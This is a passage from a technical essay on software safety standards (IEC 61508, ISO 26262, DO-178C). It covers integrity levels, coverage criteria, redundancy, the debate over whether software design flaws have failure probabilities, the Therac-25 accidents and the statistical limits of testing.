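The IEC's 2025 draft of a third edition covers the whole software life cycle, from safety requirements through architecture, detailed design, coding and several rounds of testing to later modifications. For each stage, it provides a table of techniques, with recommendations graded by systematic capability. In the 2010 edition, for example, formal methods (specifying software in mathematical language so that its properties can be proved) have no recommendation for writing requirements at capability 1, but are recommended at 2 and 3 and highly recommended at 4. A team that leaves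 out a highly recommended technique has to justify the omission. Daniels and Tudor (2022) note in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* that statistical testing is highly recommended for final software validation only at SIL 4.

An element can qualify by three routes. The most direct, Route 1S, is to develop it in compliance with the standard from the start. Route 2S is for elements that are "proven in use". The supplier needs records showing that dangerous systematic failures are sufficiently unlikely, and the earlier conditions of use must be the same as, or close to, the new ones. The statistics behind such a claim must also meet strict conditions. The Ariane unit had a good record on Ariane 4, but it would have failed the requirement for similar conditions of use because the trajectory had changed.

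Route 3S is for existing software that was not developed to the standard, such as a commercial operating system. An assessor examines its specification, its test evidence and the ways it can fail, and checks that unused functions cannot interfere with those the new system uses.

An element's capability, whichever route established it, holds only if engineers use the element as its safety manual directs. The manual states the element's limits. The specification for Ariane's inertial unit did not state the unit's limits, and the Ariane board wanted such a statement to be mandatory for every mission-critical device.

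The IEC describes its requirements for systematic faults as based on industry experience and judgement. The failures these faults cause usually cannot be quantified, but a developer who meets every requirement in the standard may consider the function's target failure measure achieved.

### ASIL-dependent methods in ISO 26262

Car makers first rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be (S1 to S3), how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters (E1 to E4) and how hard it would be for people to avoid harm (C1 to C3). The standard combines the ratings in a table, which is equivalent to adding the digits. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management (QM). Steering that turns by itself at speed is typically S3, E4 and C3, so it is ASIL D.

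The ASIL sets the methods for developing software as well as the hardware targets described earlier. As in IEC 61508, tables grade each method by level. An informal walk-through of a software unit's design is highly recommended only at ASIL A, while a formal inspection is highly recommended from B upwards. Statement coverage, which means that the tests run every line of code, is highly recommended at A and B. Branch coverage, which means that the tests take every decision both ways, is highly recommended from B to D. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means showing that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself, is highly recommended only at D.

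Suppose a program should open a valve when the plant is running and either sensor 1 or sensor 2 reads high, but the programmer typed "and" in place of "or". Two tests could cover both branches, one with both sensors high and one with both low. The program would pass both, even though the valve would stay shut if only one sensor read high. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires at least four of the eight possible input combinations, including cases where only one sensor is high, which the faulty program would fail.

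Code can be covered in this sense without being tested on the inputs that cause a failure. A single low-speed test would have covered the Ariane conversion without coming near the value that made it fail.

### Severity and development assurance in aviation

Aviation safety engineers classify each failure by its worst effect on the aircraft and the people in it. The severity sets a limit on how often the failure may occur and, separately, a development assurance level. DO-178C, the software standard that the American industry body RTCA published in 2011, lists the objectives developers must satisfy at each level. They must satisfy some of these "with independence", meaning that someone other than the person who did the work checks it.

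| Worst effect | Limit per flight hour | Level | DO-178C objectives | With independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 | 30 |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 | 18 |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 | 5 |
| Minor | 10⁻³ | D | 26 | 2 |
| No safety effect | none | E | 0 | 0 |

At level D, the developers plan the work, write high-level requirements, check them against the needs of the aircraft system, and test the finished program against the requirements. They also control versions and keep quality records, but nobody has to review the source code.

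The largest step is from D to C, which adds 36 objectives. At Level C, developers must review the detailed requirements, the architecture and the code, test the program against the detailed requirements as well, and reach full statement coverage. Level B adds seven objectives. One is decision coverage, which is similar to automotive branch coverage, and the others concern whether the design suits the target computer and whether its parts can be verified. Level A adds only two, MC/DC and a check on any compiler-generated machine code that can't be traced to the source. It also requires independence for twelve more objectives than Level B does.

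The 10⁻⁹ limit and level A therefore both apply to catastrophic failures. Hardware specialists add up failure rates and compare the sum with the limit, while software specialists satisfy the 71 objectives and contribute no number to the sum. As Daniels and Tudor point out, RTCA warns in DO-178C that a software level does not imply a failure rate, and that safety engineers cannot use levels as they use hardware rates. Under IEC 61508, by contrast, a developer who complies can treat the numerical target as met.

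Comparisons of safety levels between industries tend to hide the separate requirements for software. The chip maker Microchip compares the levels of several standards by dangerous failures per hour, with aviation's level A at most one per billion hours, and suggests that a SIL 3 system could eventually be recertified for level B. These rates give a common scale only for hardware, so a team with SIL 3 software would still have to satisfy the aviation objectives one by one.

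### Combining independent elements

Developing everything to the highest level is expensive, so all three industries let designers meet a high requirement with two independent elements developed to lower levels. A flaw in one element should then do no harm unless the other also fails.

Redmill (2000), in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, reported being told that "two SIL 2s make a SIL 3" under IEC 61508, a claim he called dangerous. At the time, only a British defence standard allowed such combinations, and it had strict rules on independence. Bishop (2005), in *SILs and Software*, complained of the opposite problem, that IEC 61508 gave no credit for using two different shutdown systems and held the software in both to the full SIL.

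According to Microchip, the 2010 edition lets designers claim systematic capability N + 1 for a combination of two sufficiently independent elements that each have capability N, but they may use an element in this way only once. Independence can come from different approaches to the same task or from different technologies. The elements must not share operating, maintenance or test procedures, or any part or service, such as a power supply, whose failure could disable both.

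The rule is cautious if the levels are read as failure probabilities. Two fully independent elements with a PFD of 10⁻¹, the upper edge of SIL 1, would fail together with a probability of 10⁻², the upper edge of SIL 2, which agrees with the rule. Two such elements at 10⁻² would reach 10⁻⁴, the upper edge of SIL 4, but the rule allows only capability 3. This caution makes sense because any small dependence between the elements matters more as the product shrinks.

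ISO 26262 calls the same idea decomposition. If QM counts as 0 and ASIL A to D as 1 to 4, the levels of the parts must add up to the original level. An ASIL D requirement can become B + B, C + A or D + QM. Engineers write the original level in brackets, as in B(D), and the hardware targets for the safety goal stay at ASIL D. In aviation, the guidance document ARP4754A lets two independent functions guard against a catastrophic failure if both are at level B, or if one is at level A and the other is at least level C.

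How independent can two teams of programmers be? Daniels and Tudor review a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which 27 programs written separately from one specification went through a million tests. Each program was very reliable by itself, but two or more failed on the same test substantially more often than independence would predict. Les Hatton later calculated from the same data that a majority vote among three versions would still fail 5 to 9 times less often than a single version. That is a useful gain, though much smaller than the one independence would give. None of the versions could have protected against a mistake in the specification, because every team worked from the same one. (Networks trained on similar data pose a related problem.)

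German (2003), in *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned*, doubted that anyone could prove two systems dissimilar, since designers tend to make the same mistakes. He also expected dissimilar systems to disagree more often, making the whole less reliable. Daniels and Tudor report that the European regulator EASA told a meeting it would not accept development assurance as the only protection against a shared error that causes a total loss of flight controls. EASA said it did not require dissimilar software but wanted some independent protection, while the American regulator took a different view.

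### From rigour to fewer dangerous flaws

All three schemes depend on the inference that the more demanding methods used at higher levels prevent or find more flaws, so fewer dangerous flaws remain and the system fails dangerously less often. To claim a particular failure rate, an engineer must also assume that the methods reduce failures enough to reach it. In IEC 61508, the limit on dangerous failures is ten times stricter at each level than at the one below.

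Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, call this a large inductive gap. Integrity concerns how often a system will fail, and assurance concerns how confident people can justifiably be in it. Complying with a standard gives confidence in the process, but a further argument has to connect that confidence to the product's behaviour.

Bishop tried to put numbers on part of the gap. Suppose a program contains N dangerous faults, engineers test it for T hours under realistic conditions, and they fix each fault the first time it causes a failure. A theorem he developed with Robin Bloomfield then limits the dangerous failure rate λ:

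λ ≤ N ÷ (eT), where e ≈ 2.718

Faults that trigger at an intermediate rate can add the most to the failure rate λ, because frequent ones will probably be found and removed in testing and very rare ones add little. With 10,000 hours of testing, a program can meet the SIL 1 limit of 10⁻⁵ failures per hour if the expected number of dangerous faults, N, is at most 0.27, which means roughly a 73% chance that it has none. For SIL 4, N can be at most 0.0003. Each level requires a tenth as many dangerous faults as the level below, and Bishop found no technical basis for expecting the recommended techniques to achieve that reduction.

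He then applied the method to a real project that followed a SIL 1 process:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| New code | 200,000 lines |
| Faults found in development | 800, of which 25 were dangerous |
| Estimated faults left at release to operational testing | 20 to 40, of which 1 or 2 were dangerous |
| Final testing | 1,060 hours |
| Predicted worst-case time between dangerous failures | 1,440 to 2,880 hours |
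| Later operation | 3,000 hours with no dangerous failure |
| Time between dangerous failures that SIL 1 requires | at least 100,000 hours |

The 3,000 hours fit the prediction but are far too few to show that the system met SIL 1. Bishop's most favourable guess, 14,000 hours between dangerous failures, is also well short of SIL 1. The system was acceptable only because other protection limited the consequences of a failure.

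The number of dangerous faults left in a program depends on its length as much as on the development process. The same process applied to 10,000 lines might leave about 0.05 dangerous faults, which would be few enough for SIL 1 after 10,000 hours of testing. A standard that links techniques to levels without considering program length cannot be right about the failure rate for both program sizes.

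### What the evidence shows

Some evidence supports the earlier steps of the inference. Around 1996, analysts examined software for the Lockheed C-130J, a military transport aircraft, using static analysis, which studies code without running it. Daniels (2019), who had led one of the teams, recalled the results in *Thorough Test Suite?*, a mailing-list discussion. Programs in the language Ada had fewer anomalies on average than programs in C, and automatically generated code had fewer than handwritten code. In a message that Thomas (2019) quoted in the same discussion, Daniels said that the best program had one anomaly in 250 lines, while the worst, written in C, had one in every two. The best program's developers had specified it mathematically, written it in SPARK, a restricted form of Ada designed for proof, and checked it with proof tools.

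This 125-fold difference is striking, but only one program used SPARK. The worst program came from a supplier that had never developed safety-critical software and had hired a single contractor to write it. If better developers tend to choose better methods, the difference may reflect their skill rather than the methods.

Daniels and Tudor describe a more controlled comparison from 2018, in which the University of Warwick planted 48 errors in the requirements and designs of six automotive functions. Human review, an established checking tool and a tool based on formal methods each found all 48. The formal tool, which Tudor's company makes, also found a 49th error that nobody had planted, and it worked 60 to 80% faster. Even at face value, the trial shows that formal methods save time but shows almost nothing about whether they leave fewer flaws, since human review also found every planted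 error.

There is less evidence about whole levels. German compared C-130J software at levels A and B and found no significant difference in the anomalies that static analysis revealed, although only level A requires MC/DC. Critics of DO-178B, the 1992 predecessor of DO-178C, could cite this as proof that the extra testing achieves nothing. Daniels objected that most of the code had not yet been through DO-178B verification when the analysts examined it. The analysts had also counted everything from potentially catastrophic defects to spelling mistakes in documents, and the certification representative rejected the worst program, so it never flew. Thomas, who had relied on German's article, replied that it had misled him.

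If Daniels's account is right, the comparison cannot measure what MC/DC achieves, because most of the testing that separates the two levels had not happened yet.

### The critics

Redmill argued that the processes assigned to each SIL come from value judgements about what would support a reasonable claim. However good they are and however carefully people follow them, they do not necessarily achieve the level, and if they did, nobody could prove it. Evidence that a team followed the SIL 3 process raises confidence in the system by some unknown amount. Redmill warned against a tempting argument, identified by Hamilton and Rees, that a team asked for a SIL 3 system must have built one because it followed the SIL 3 process.

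In *Software Safety*, McDermid (2001) asked whether risk varies with integrity level as the standards assume. Habli and colleagues quote his conclusion that the evidence does not support the assumption that higher levels produce software with lower failure rates. He did not consider his assessment conclusive, but he called the assumption questionable "at minimum". In a companion paper from the same year, McDermid and David Pumfrey asked why there was no consensus on software safety. According to German, the British defence standard 00-55 relied on formal methods and static analysis, while the civil aviation authorities only suggested that developers consider formal methods. Such differences would be harder to maintain if there were good data on which techniques prevent dangerous failures.

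Short (2019), in *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, points out that the European railway software standard assigns the same measures to SIL 3 and SIL 4, although their tolerable failure rates differ by a factor of ten. The same measures cannot explain a tenfold difference in software failures.

Good data for comparing standards are hard to get, for reasons that have little to do with the standards' quality. According to *Software Safety Arguments*, software failures are difficult to detect in accidents, failure data are commercially sensitive, and the software has to fail extremely rarely. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, add that good safety-critical software should show no faults after development and no failures in service, so counting either is a poor way to compare standards.

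Habli and colleagues would keep the development methods but require an explicit argument about the product. For the pressure valve that should open at 2.6 bar, a record that two engineers reviewed the code is evidence about the process. Evidence about the product could be a test in which the valve stays shut at 2.5 bar and opens at 2.6, or a proof that the program compares the reading with the right limit. Following a process standard usually produces both kinds of evidence, and developers would have to explain in the safety argument why it is enough for the valve's function. This makes gaps easier to see, though it still does not produce a failure rate.

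### The defence from service records

The low failure rate of rigorously developed systems suggests that the rigour helps. Short estimated that railway equipment claimed to meet SIL 4 had accumulated about 7.1×10⁸ hours of service, with 3×10⁸ from train-borne control units and 4.1×10⁸ from four types of signal interlocking, which prevent conflicting train movements. He knew of no accident caused by an unsafe failure of this equipment. Assuming one such accident gives a cautious rate of 1.4×10⁻⁹ accidents per hour.

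SIL 4 limits the rate of unsafe failures, however, and most unsafe signalling failures do not cause an accident. Short estimated the failure rate using the British record of trains passing signals at danger, which had led to about one accident per 500 serious incidents. The same ratio for signalling failures would imply up to 7×10⁻⁷ unsafe failures per hour, within the SIL 2 band. He expected the real rate to be lower because he had left out a great deal of equipment for lack of data. With plausible guesses for some of it, his estimate fell to about 10⁻⁸ per hour, the edge of SIL 4. The signalling record is therefore good but does not confirm SIL 4. It also includes interlockings older than the railway standards and has no group of SIL 2 systems for comparison.

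Aviation has the stronger record. Daniels and Tudor reported that, with 27,012 commercial jets in service and nearly 30 years of experience with DO-178B and its successor, no passenger aircraft had been destroyed in an accident ascribed to software developed under these standards failing to implement its requirements correctly. They concluded that the standards' objectives had been sufficient for certifying aircraft software. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, also acknowledge aviation's good safety record but maintain that little is known about whether the standards work. Aircraft software also benefits from experienced companies, cautious regulators, backup systems and trained pilots, and we cannot use the record to separate their effects from those of the 71 objectives. The record is good evidence that the whole arrangement works, but weaker evidence that level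 A software has fewer dangerous flaws than level B software.

The record also leaves out mistakes in the requirements themselves. Daniels and Tudor regard these as the weak link and give examples. In Warsaw in 1993, an Airbus A320 overran the runway partly because its software delayed the spoilers and thrust reversers until both main landing gear legs registered the aircraft's weight. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the software applied full nose-down trim after a sensor failed. In each case the software did what its requirements specified. These are systematic failures by the IEC's definition. Most of the objectives that DO-178C adds above level D would not have caught them, because those objectives check the design and code against the requirements, which were already wrong.

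## Whether a design flaw can have a failure probability

The mistyped limit of 26 bar makes valve Y fail on every demand, so one realistic test would reveal it. Flaws that survive into service usually cause failures only under rarer conditions, such as a trajectory that nobody simulated. The IEC defines integrity as a probability that covers failures from such flaws, while aviation's standards assign these flaws no failure rate. Engineers still disagree about whether that probability is meaningful.

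### A probability that comes from the inputs

The argument for a probability has three steps. A program does the same thing whenever it receives the same input in the same internal state, so a flaw causes failure on a fixed set of inputs. In use, inputs arrive with certain frequencies. The chance that the next input causes a failure is therefore the total probability of the inputs in the failing set:

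probability of failure = sum of the probabilities of all inputs on which the program fails

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) gives this formula for a trained neural network. The network, too, returns the same output for the same input once training has stopped, so all the uncertainty is about which input comes next.

Suppose valve Y's program reads the pressure once a second. To filter out electrical noise, it ignores any reading more than 0.5 bar above the last one it accepted. The designers overlooked that the pressure can really rise that fast. When it does, the program rejects one reading after another and the valve stays shut. Two plants use identical copies of the program:

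| Pressure rise during a demand | What the valve does | Share of demands, plant A | Share of demands, plant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 bar per second | Opens | 80% | 40% |
| 0.1 to 0.5 bar per second | Opens | 19.95% | 55% |
| Above 0.5 bar per second | Stays shut | 0.05% | 5% |
| **PFD from this flaw** | | **5×10⁻⁴** | **5×10⁻²** |

The program is in the SIL 3 band at plant A and the SIL 1 band at plant B. With one demand every 10 years, the flaw would cause an accident about once in 20,000 years at plant A and once in 200 years at plant B. A program's failure probability therefore means little unless the pattern of use is also stated.

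Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, describe a Therac-20, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, that the University of Chicago used to teach students. Its fuses and breakers could trip three times a week when a new class started, then not for months. Frank Borger, the physicist there, noticed that new students made many kinds of typing mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Certain editing sequences triggered a software flaw, and a protective circuit then shut the machine down. The failure rate therefore depended on who was typing, even though the software stayed the same all year.

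### Where the premises are weak

A program always gives the same response to the same input only if "input" includes everything that affects the response, including data stored from earlier runs. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that adds 1 to a 16-bit counter on each run and gives a wrong output when the counter returns to zero. It works correctly 65,535 times, then fails on the next run.

One answer is that the program fails on one run in 65,536, so someone who doesn't know the count should give each run a failure probability of about 1.5×10⁻⁵. This average is correct, but the failures may not be spread evenly. If a company starts 1,000 copies on the same day and uses them equally, they will all fail at about the same time. A test team that restarts the program every 10,000 runs will never see the failure. Daniels and Tudor make a similar objection to adding up hours from many copies,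 since running a million copies for one hour each gives no evidence about the second hour. Test runs need to last as long as runs in service. Littlewood and Strigini (2022) reply in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* that they explained how to deal with stored state as early as 1997, in work for the European Space Agency.

The frequencies of the inputs must also stay roughly stable. A program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without a failure, and then fail on 29 February 2020. Littlewood and Strigini call it a textbook mistake to test such a program without sampling all the dates on which people will use it. They are right about dates, which any careful tester would think of, but their advice helps less with conditions that nobody has thought of. Daniels and Tudor stress how hard it is to identify everything a program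 depends on in its environment. Ariane 5's developers, for example, missed their software's dependence on the rocket's trajectory.

Past frequencies are no guide if an attacker can choose the input. Daniels and Tudor give the example of a hidden trigger planted in the code, which might do nothing for years until it meets the conditions its author chose.

Nobody can calculate the sum directly, because nobody knows which inputs are in the failing set. If valve Y's designers knew, they would fix the filter. They have to estimate the probability from a sample of runs. Tudor suggested on a mailing list that this leads to absurd results, because a program would be 100% reliable if its trial users found no errors, then 0% reliable for a customer who always hit the one error they missed. *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)* (Thomas, 2015) answers that statistics need a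 sample that is large and representative enough. That reply seems sufficient, because a limited sample without failures doesn't make the probability zero, and the unlucky customer has a different pattern of use, as plant B does.

Repairing a flaw changes the program and its failing set. Daniels and Tudor compare a program that runs for 10,000 hours without failing with one that fails 10 times in that period and whose developers then fix all 10 flaws. Neither program has a known flaw at the end, but only the first record gives much reason to expect another 10,000 hours without failure. Daniels and Tudor would restart the count of failure-free hours after any change unless someone can justify keeping the earlier data. Flaws also cluster. In a numerical library that Hopkins and Hatton analysed, about 80% of the components had no known defect, so finding a flaw in one component makes further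 flaws there more likely.

How much these problems matter depends on the system. The simplest statistical model, a Bernoulli process, assumes that every demand has the same probability of failure, regardless of the outcome of the others. Littlewood and Strigini consider this reasonable for systems that shut down nuclear reactors. Demands may be a year apart, so one outcome should hardly affect the next, and there are good arguments that the probability stays about the same for some time. For cases where the probability changes, they point to more general models that let it vary.

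### Whether a flaw exists and how often it is triggered

The probability that a program contains a certain flaw is different from the probability that the flaw, if present, causes a failure on the next demand. The two multiply:

probability of failure on the next demand = chance that the flaw exists × chance that a demand triggers it if it does

Take two programs with the same product:

| | Program 1 | Program 2 |
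|---|---|---|
| Chance that the flaw exists | 50% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Share of demands that trigger it | 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| Probability of failure on the next demand | 5×10⁻⁵ | 5×10⁻⁵ |
| Chance of at least one failure in 20,000 demands across all copies | 43% | 0.01% |
| Chance that 100 realistic tests reveal the flaw if it exists | 1% | practically 100% |

For both programs, the probability of failure on the next demand is in the SIL 4 band. A company that installs program 1 in hundreds of plants has nearly an even chance of at least one failure in 20,000 demands. If the company installs program 2 instead, it will almost certainly have no failures, but if the flaw exists, half of all demands will fail.

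A finished program either has a flaw or doesn't, so the chance that a flaw exists expresses how confident someone is in the developers' work. The chance of triggering the flaw is a real-world frequency, which varies from plant to plant. Daniels and Tudor say that the answer to a mechanical engineer who wants a reliability figure for software is "either a '1' or a '0'". That answer fits whether a program is free of flaws, but not how often a flawed program will fail.

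Estimates of software quality often mix up how many errors a program contains with how often they are triggered. Ladkin reports that typical safety-critical code has about one error per 1,000 lines, and that some organisations achieve one in 25,000 by using formal methods throughout. He sees a wide gap between even the better figure and SIL 3, which allows at most one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. But errors per line can't be compared directly with failures per hour, because they don't measure how often the errors are triggered. At the better rate, a program of 100,000 lines would contain about four errors. It might fail every day or once in a million years, depending on how often its inputs reach them.

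Ladkin bridges the gap by assuming the worst, that any error may cause a dangerous failure, since it is rarely possible to predict what an error will do. This is a sensible precaution, but it gives no failure rate. Ladkin (2005) had earlier used similar error densities to argue that nobody can be confident, before testing, that software fails less than once in a million hours. That conclusion may well be right, but it needs evidence about how rarely the remaining errors are triggered as well as how many there are. Bishop's bound, N ÷ (eT), needed no evidence about trigger rates because it assumed the least favourable one.

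Development rigour mainly reduces the chance that flaws exist, while SIL bands set limits on how often the system may fail. This is one reason nobody can convert a level of rigour into a failure rate without further assumptions.

### The case against a number

RTCA explains its warning that a DO-178C software level implies no failure rate. Many published methods predict reliability from development data, such as a program's structure or how quickly defects turn up, but RTCA gives no guidance on them because those available at the time "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Pai says aviation intentionally avoids failure probabilities for software.

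RTCA rejects ways of estimating a failure probability for design flaws, but does not deny that one exists. The IEC is more willing to use numbers, and an annex to IEC 61508 gives the amount of failure-free experience needed to claim each SIL for existing software. Ladkin, who helped to rewrite the annex, reports in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published* (2022) that nearly everyone agrees it is not enough, but that there is a lot of disagreement about what to add.

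Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that measuring software safety through random failures is "technically infeasible" and does not help anyone find the design problems that cause the failures. Hardware safety methods work because engineers know what each part should do and have measured how often such parts fail at random, but software failures come from the design. Khlaaf's example is a race condition, in which two parts of a program wrongly access the same data at the same time. Khlaaf considers measuring random failures even less suitable for machine learning systems, because they are larger, more complex and harder to predict.

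If "random failures" means failures from decay and disturbance, Khlaaf is right that software design flaws don't cause any. But the input-based account doesn't need decay or disturbance, because the randomness comes from the inputs. Whether it is feasible to measure the failure probability depends on how low a probability someone needs to show. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, the software-based primary protection system had to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. Littlewood and Strigini report that statistical testing eventually demonstrated this with high confidence. This target could be modest because a different system backed up the primary one.

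Khlaaf's point about design problems is harder to answer. Engineers could not learn from a PFD of 5×10⁻⁴ at plant A that the noise filter is at fault, or that plant B should not install the program. Someone who reviewed the filter and asked how fast the pressure can rise might discover both. But a review cannot measure the remaining risk from flaws the reviewers missed, and the operator still has to decide whether to run the plant.

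### The reply

Littlewood and Strigini accuse Daniels and Tudor of confusing three problems: misuse of a statistical method, a model that doesn't fit the system, and too little evidence to support a claim. The 29 February example is a misuse of a method. A Bernoulli process may fit a reactor's protection system but not a program whose behaviour depends on thousands of earlier inputs. Having too little evidence for a claim is a reason to make a weaker one.

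Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, argues that the examples do not meet the conditions for a Bernoulli process, so they can't show that the model is flawed where the conditions hold. The logic is sound, but in practice anyone who wants to use the model has to show that a particular system meets the conditions, and that argument will leave out any dependence nobody has noticed. Ladkin himself thought the warning about misuse was apt. In a mailing-list message (*Safety-Critical Systems eJournal*, 2022), he expected engineers who reason about probability as Daniels and Tudor describe to make many mistakes.

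Daniels and Tudor conclude from nearly 30 years of service that DO-178B and DO-178C have been sufficient. Littlewood and Strigini reply that this is itself a statistical argument, though an informal one. To apply it to a new aircraft, its supporters would have to show that most earlier systems really achieved 10⁻⁹ and that following the standards was the reason. They could then estimate the chance that the next system will achieve it too. Littlewood and Strigini expect that this estimate alone would almost certainly leave too high a probability of catastrophic failure over the life of an aircraft type, although testing and service could reduce it.

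Neither side believes that testing software before it enters service can demonstrate 10⁻⁹. They disagree about modest targets, where Littlewood and Strigini have the better argument. For a simple protection system with rare, well-understood demands, a measured probability is a better guide to the remaining risk than a record of good practice. Daniels and Tudor's doubts are harder to dismiss for large programs in changing environments.

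### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 came after the related machine in Chicago, and both inherited software from the older Therac-6. The Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent an overdose, but Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) relied on software for much of that protection in the Therac-25. Clinics installed 11 Therac-25s. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses, which caused deaths and serious injuries.

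AECL had analysed the machine's safety in March 1983 with a fault tree, a diagram that traces a hazard back to its possible causes and combines their probabilities. AECL gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ and "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4×10⁻⁹. Leveson and Turner found no justification for either number in AECL's report. AECL stated that testing had reduced programming errors and that the analysis excluded any that remained. It attributed computer errors to faulty hardware and to random disturbances such as alpha particles. Excluding software flaws had the same effect as giving them a probability of zero.

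One such flaw caused two fatal overdoses in Tyler, Texas, in March and April 1986. The operator typed "x" for X-rays when the treatment needed "e" for electrons, moved the cursor up to correct it and returned to the bottom of the screen, all within 8 seconds. The program was setting magnets during that time and missed the change. The turntable moved to its electron position, but the beam kept its X-ray settings, which use about 100 times as much current. The first patient should have received 180 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), but later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads.

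The Therac-25's accident record gives a rough check on AECL's fault tree. The eleven machines cannot have run for more than about 400,000 hours combined in the four years to January 1987, so six overdoses imply a rate of at least 1.5×10⁻⁵ per hour, which is too high even for SIL 1. Leveson and Turner could link only three of the six to particular software flaws. Those three give a rate nearly 2,000 times AECL's figure for a wrong mode, if that figure is read as an hourly rate.

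To estimate the true failure rate in advance, testers would have had to type like experienced operators. The Tyler operator had become faster with practice, so the failing input grew more likely while the program stayed the same. AECL could not reproduce the fault until the hospital's physicist explained that the editing had to be quick. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the software had undergone 2,700 hours of testing, then clarified that this meant hours of use. More hours of use by slow typists would not have revealed the flaw.

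A different flaw caused the overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987, and it resembles the counter that Daniels and Tudor imagined. The program added 1 to an 8-bit variable on each pass through a setup routine and skipped a check of the turntable's position whenever the variable was zero, which happened on every 256th pass. If the operator's timing was unrelated to the count, each press of the "set" button had about a 1 in 256 chance of coinciding with a zero. An overdose presumably needed other conditions as well, or the clinics would have seen far more of them. The probability of this failure is therefore hard to work out, even with the code.

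AECL's numbers also made the accidents harder to recognise. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL suspected a faulty switch but could not reproduce the failure. It redesigned the switch system and claimed that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. When a patient in Yakima developed burns that December, the hospital staff did not believe the machine had malfunctioned, and their physicist later cited AECL's claim as a reason. Leveson and Turner object that such analyses leave out factors that are hard to quantify, and that these factors may matter more than everything the analyses include.

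This supports Khlaaf's warning that hardware methods can hide design problems. It is weaker evidence against the input-based account, because AECL never tried to estimate how often operators would trigger a software flaw.

AECL's next analysis included software and gave every software event a "generic failure rate" of 10⁻⁴ per hour, based on the machine's past performance. This rate is much closer to the accident record, but *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar in Leveson and Turner's article, compares its use to assigning one failure rate to every possible failure of a car. AECL also hired a consultant to inspect the code. The consultant found no faulty path in the functions that scan the beam and select its energy, but the code was too complex to give high confidence in them. AECL therefore added computer-independent interlocks for both functions. The Therac-20 in Chicago had similar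 protection, so the Tyler flaw blew fuses there but injured nobody.

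## What testing and service history can show about hidden flaws

The maker of the Therac-25 told users that its software had been used for 2,700 hours. Even if all those hours had been realistic and free of failures, they would have supported, at 99% confidence, only the claim that the software failed no more than once every 590 hours or so on average. The same statistical limit applies to what anyone can learn about software by testing it or watching it in service.

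### The length of a failure-free test

If a program's true probability of failure on demand (PFD) is p and demands are independent, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, or very nearly e^(−np) when p is small. For 99% confidence, testers choose n so that a program with a PFD exactly at the target would pass only 1% of the time:

e^(−np) = 0.01, so n ≈ 4.6 ÷ p

A worse program would pass even less often. The same formula works for a dangerous failure frequency (PFH), with hours in place of demands. For 95% confidence, the constant is 3.0 instead of 4.6.

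| Target | Failure-free testing for 99% confidence | Time on one test system |
|---|---|---|
| PFD of 10⁻² | 460 demands | 1.6 days |
| PFD of 10⁻³ | 4,600 demands | 16 days |
| PFD of 10⁻⁴ | 46,000 demands | 160 days |
| PFD of 10⁻⁵ | 460,000 demands | 4.4 years |
| PFH of 10⁻⁵ | 460,000 hours | 53 years |
| PFH of 10⁻⁷ | 46 million hours | 5,250 years |
| PFH of 10⁻⁹ | 4.6 billion hours | 525,000 years |

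The times for demands assume that each test takes five minutes. Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield reported this average for the protection software at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (1998). They thought testing might justify a PFD of about 10⁻⁴, at considerable expense, but not one far below that.

The 99% figure means that a program that misses the target would fail the test at least 99 times in 100. This differs from the probability that a program that passed meets the target, which also depends on how good the program was likely to be before the test.

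Good programs can also fail the test. A program ten times better than the target passes only 63% of the time, and one a hundred times better passes about 95% of the time. Developers therefore need to beat the target by a wide margin to have a good chance of demonstrating that they have met it.

### Why 10⁻⁹ per hour is out of reach

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long testers would wait for the first failure of an aircraft system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing in a 10-hour flight. With one copy on test, the average wait is about 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies it is 114 years, and they thought that budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies.

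Fixing flaws during testing helps little. Reliability growth models use the failures already found and fixed to predict how often the repaired program will fail. Butler and Finelli fitted one to an experimental program whose chance of failure per input had fallen from 98% to below 0.1% as its flaws were fixed. A flight control program that reads ten inputs a second would need a chance of failure of about 3×10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 flaws to reach that level, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For five other programs from the same experiment, the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

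The wait for the next failure grows because testing first removes the flaws that cause frequent failures, so each later repair improves the program less. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data from some large systems in which about a third of the flaws each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

They also worked out what to expect after T hours without a failure. An observer who starts out treating every failure rate as equally plausible should believe that

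chance of surviving another t hours = T ÷ (T + t)

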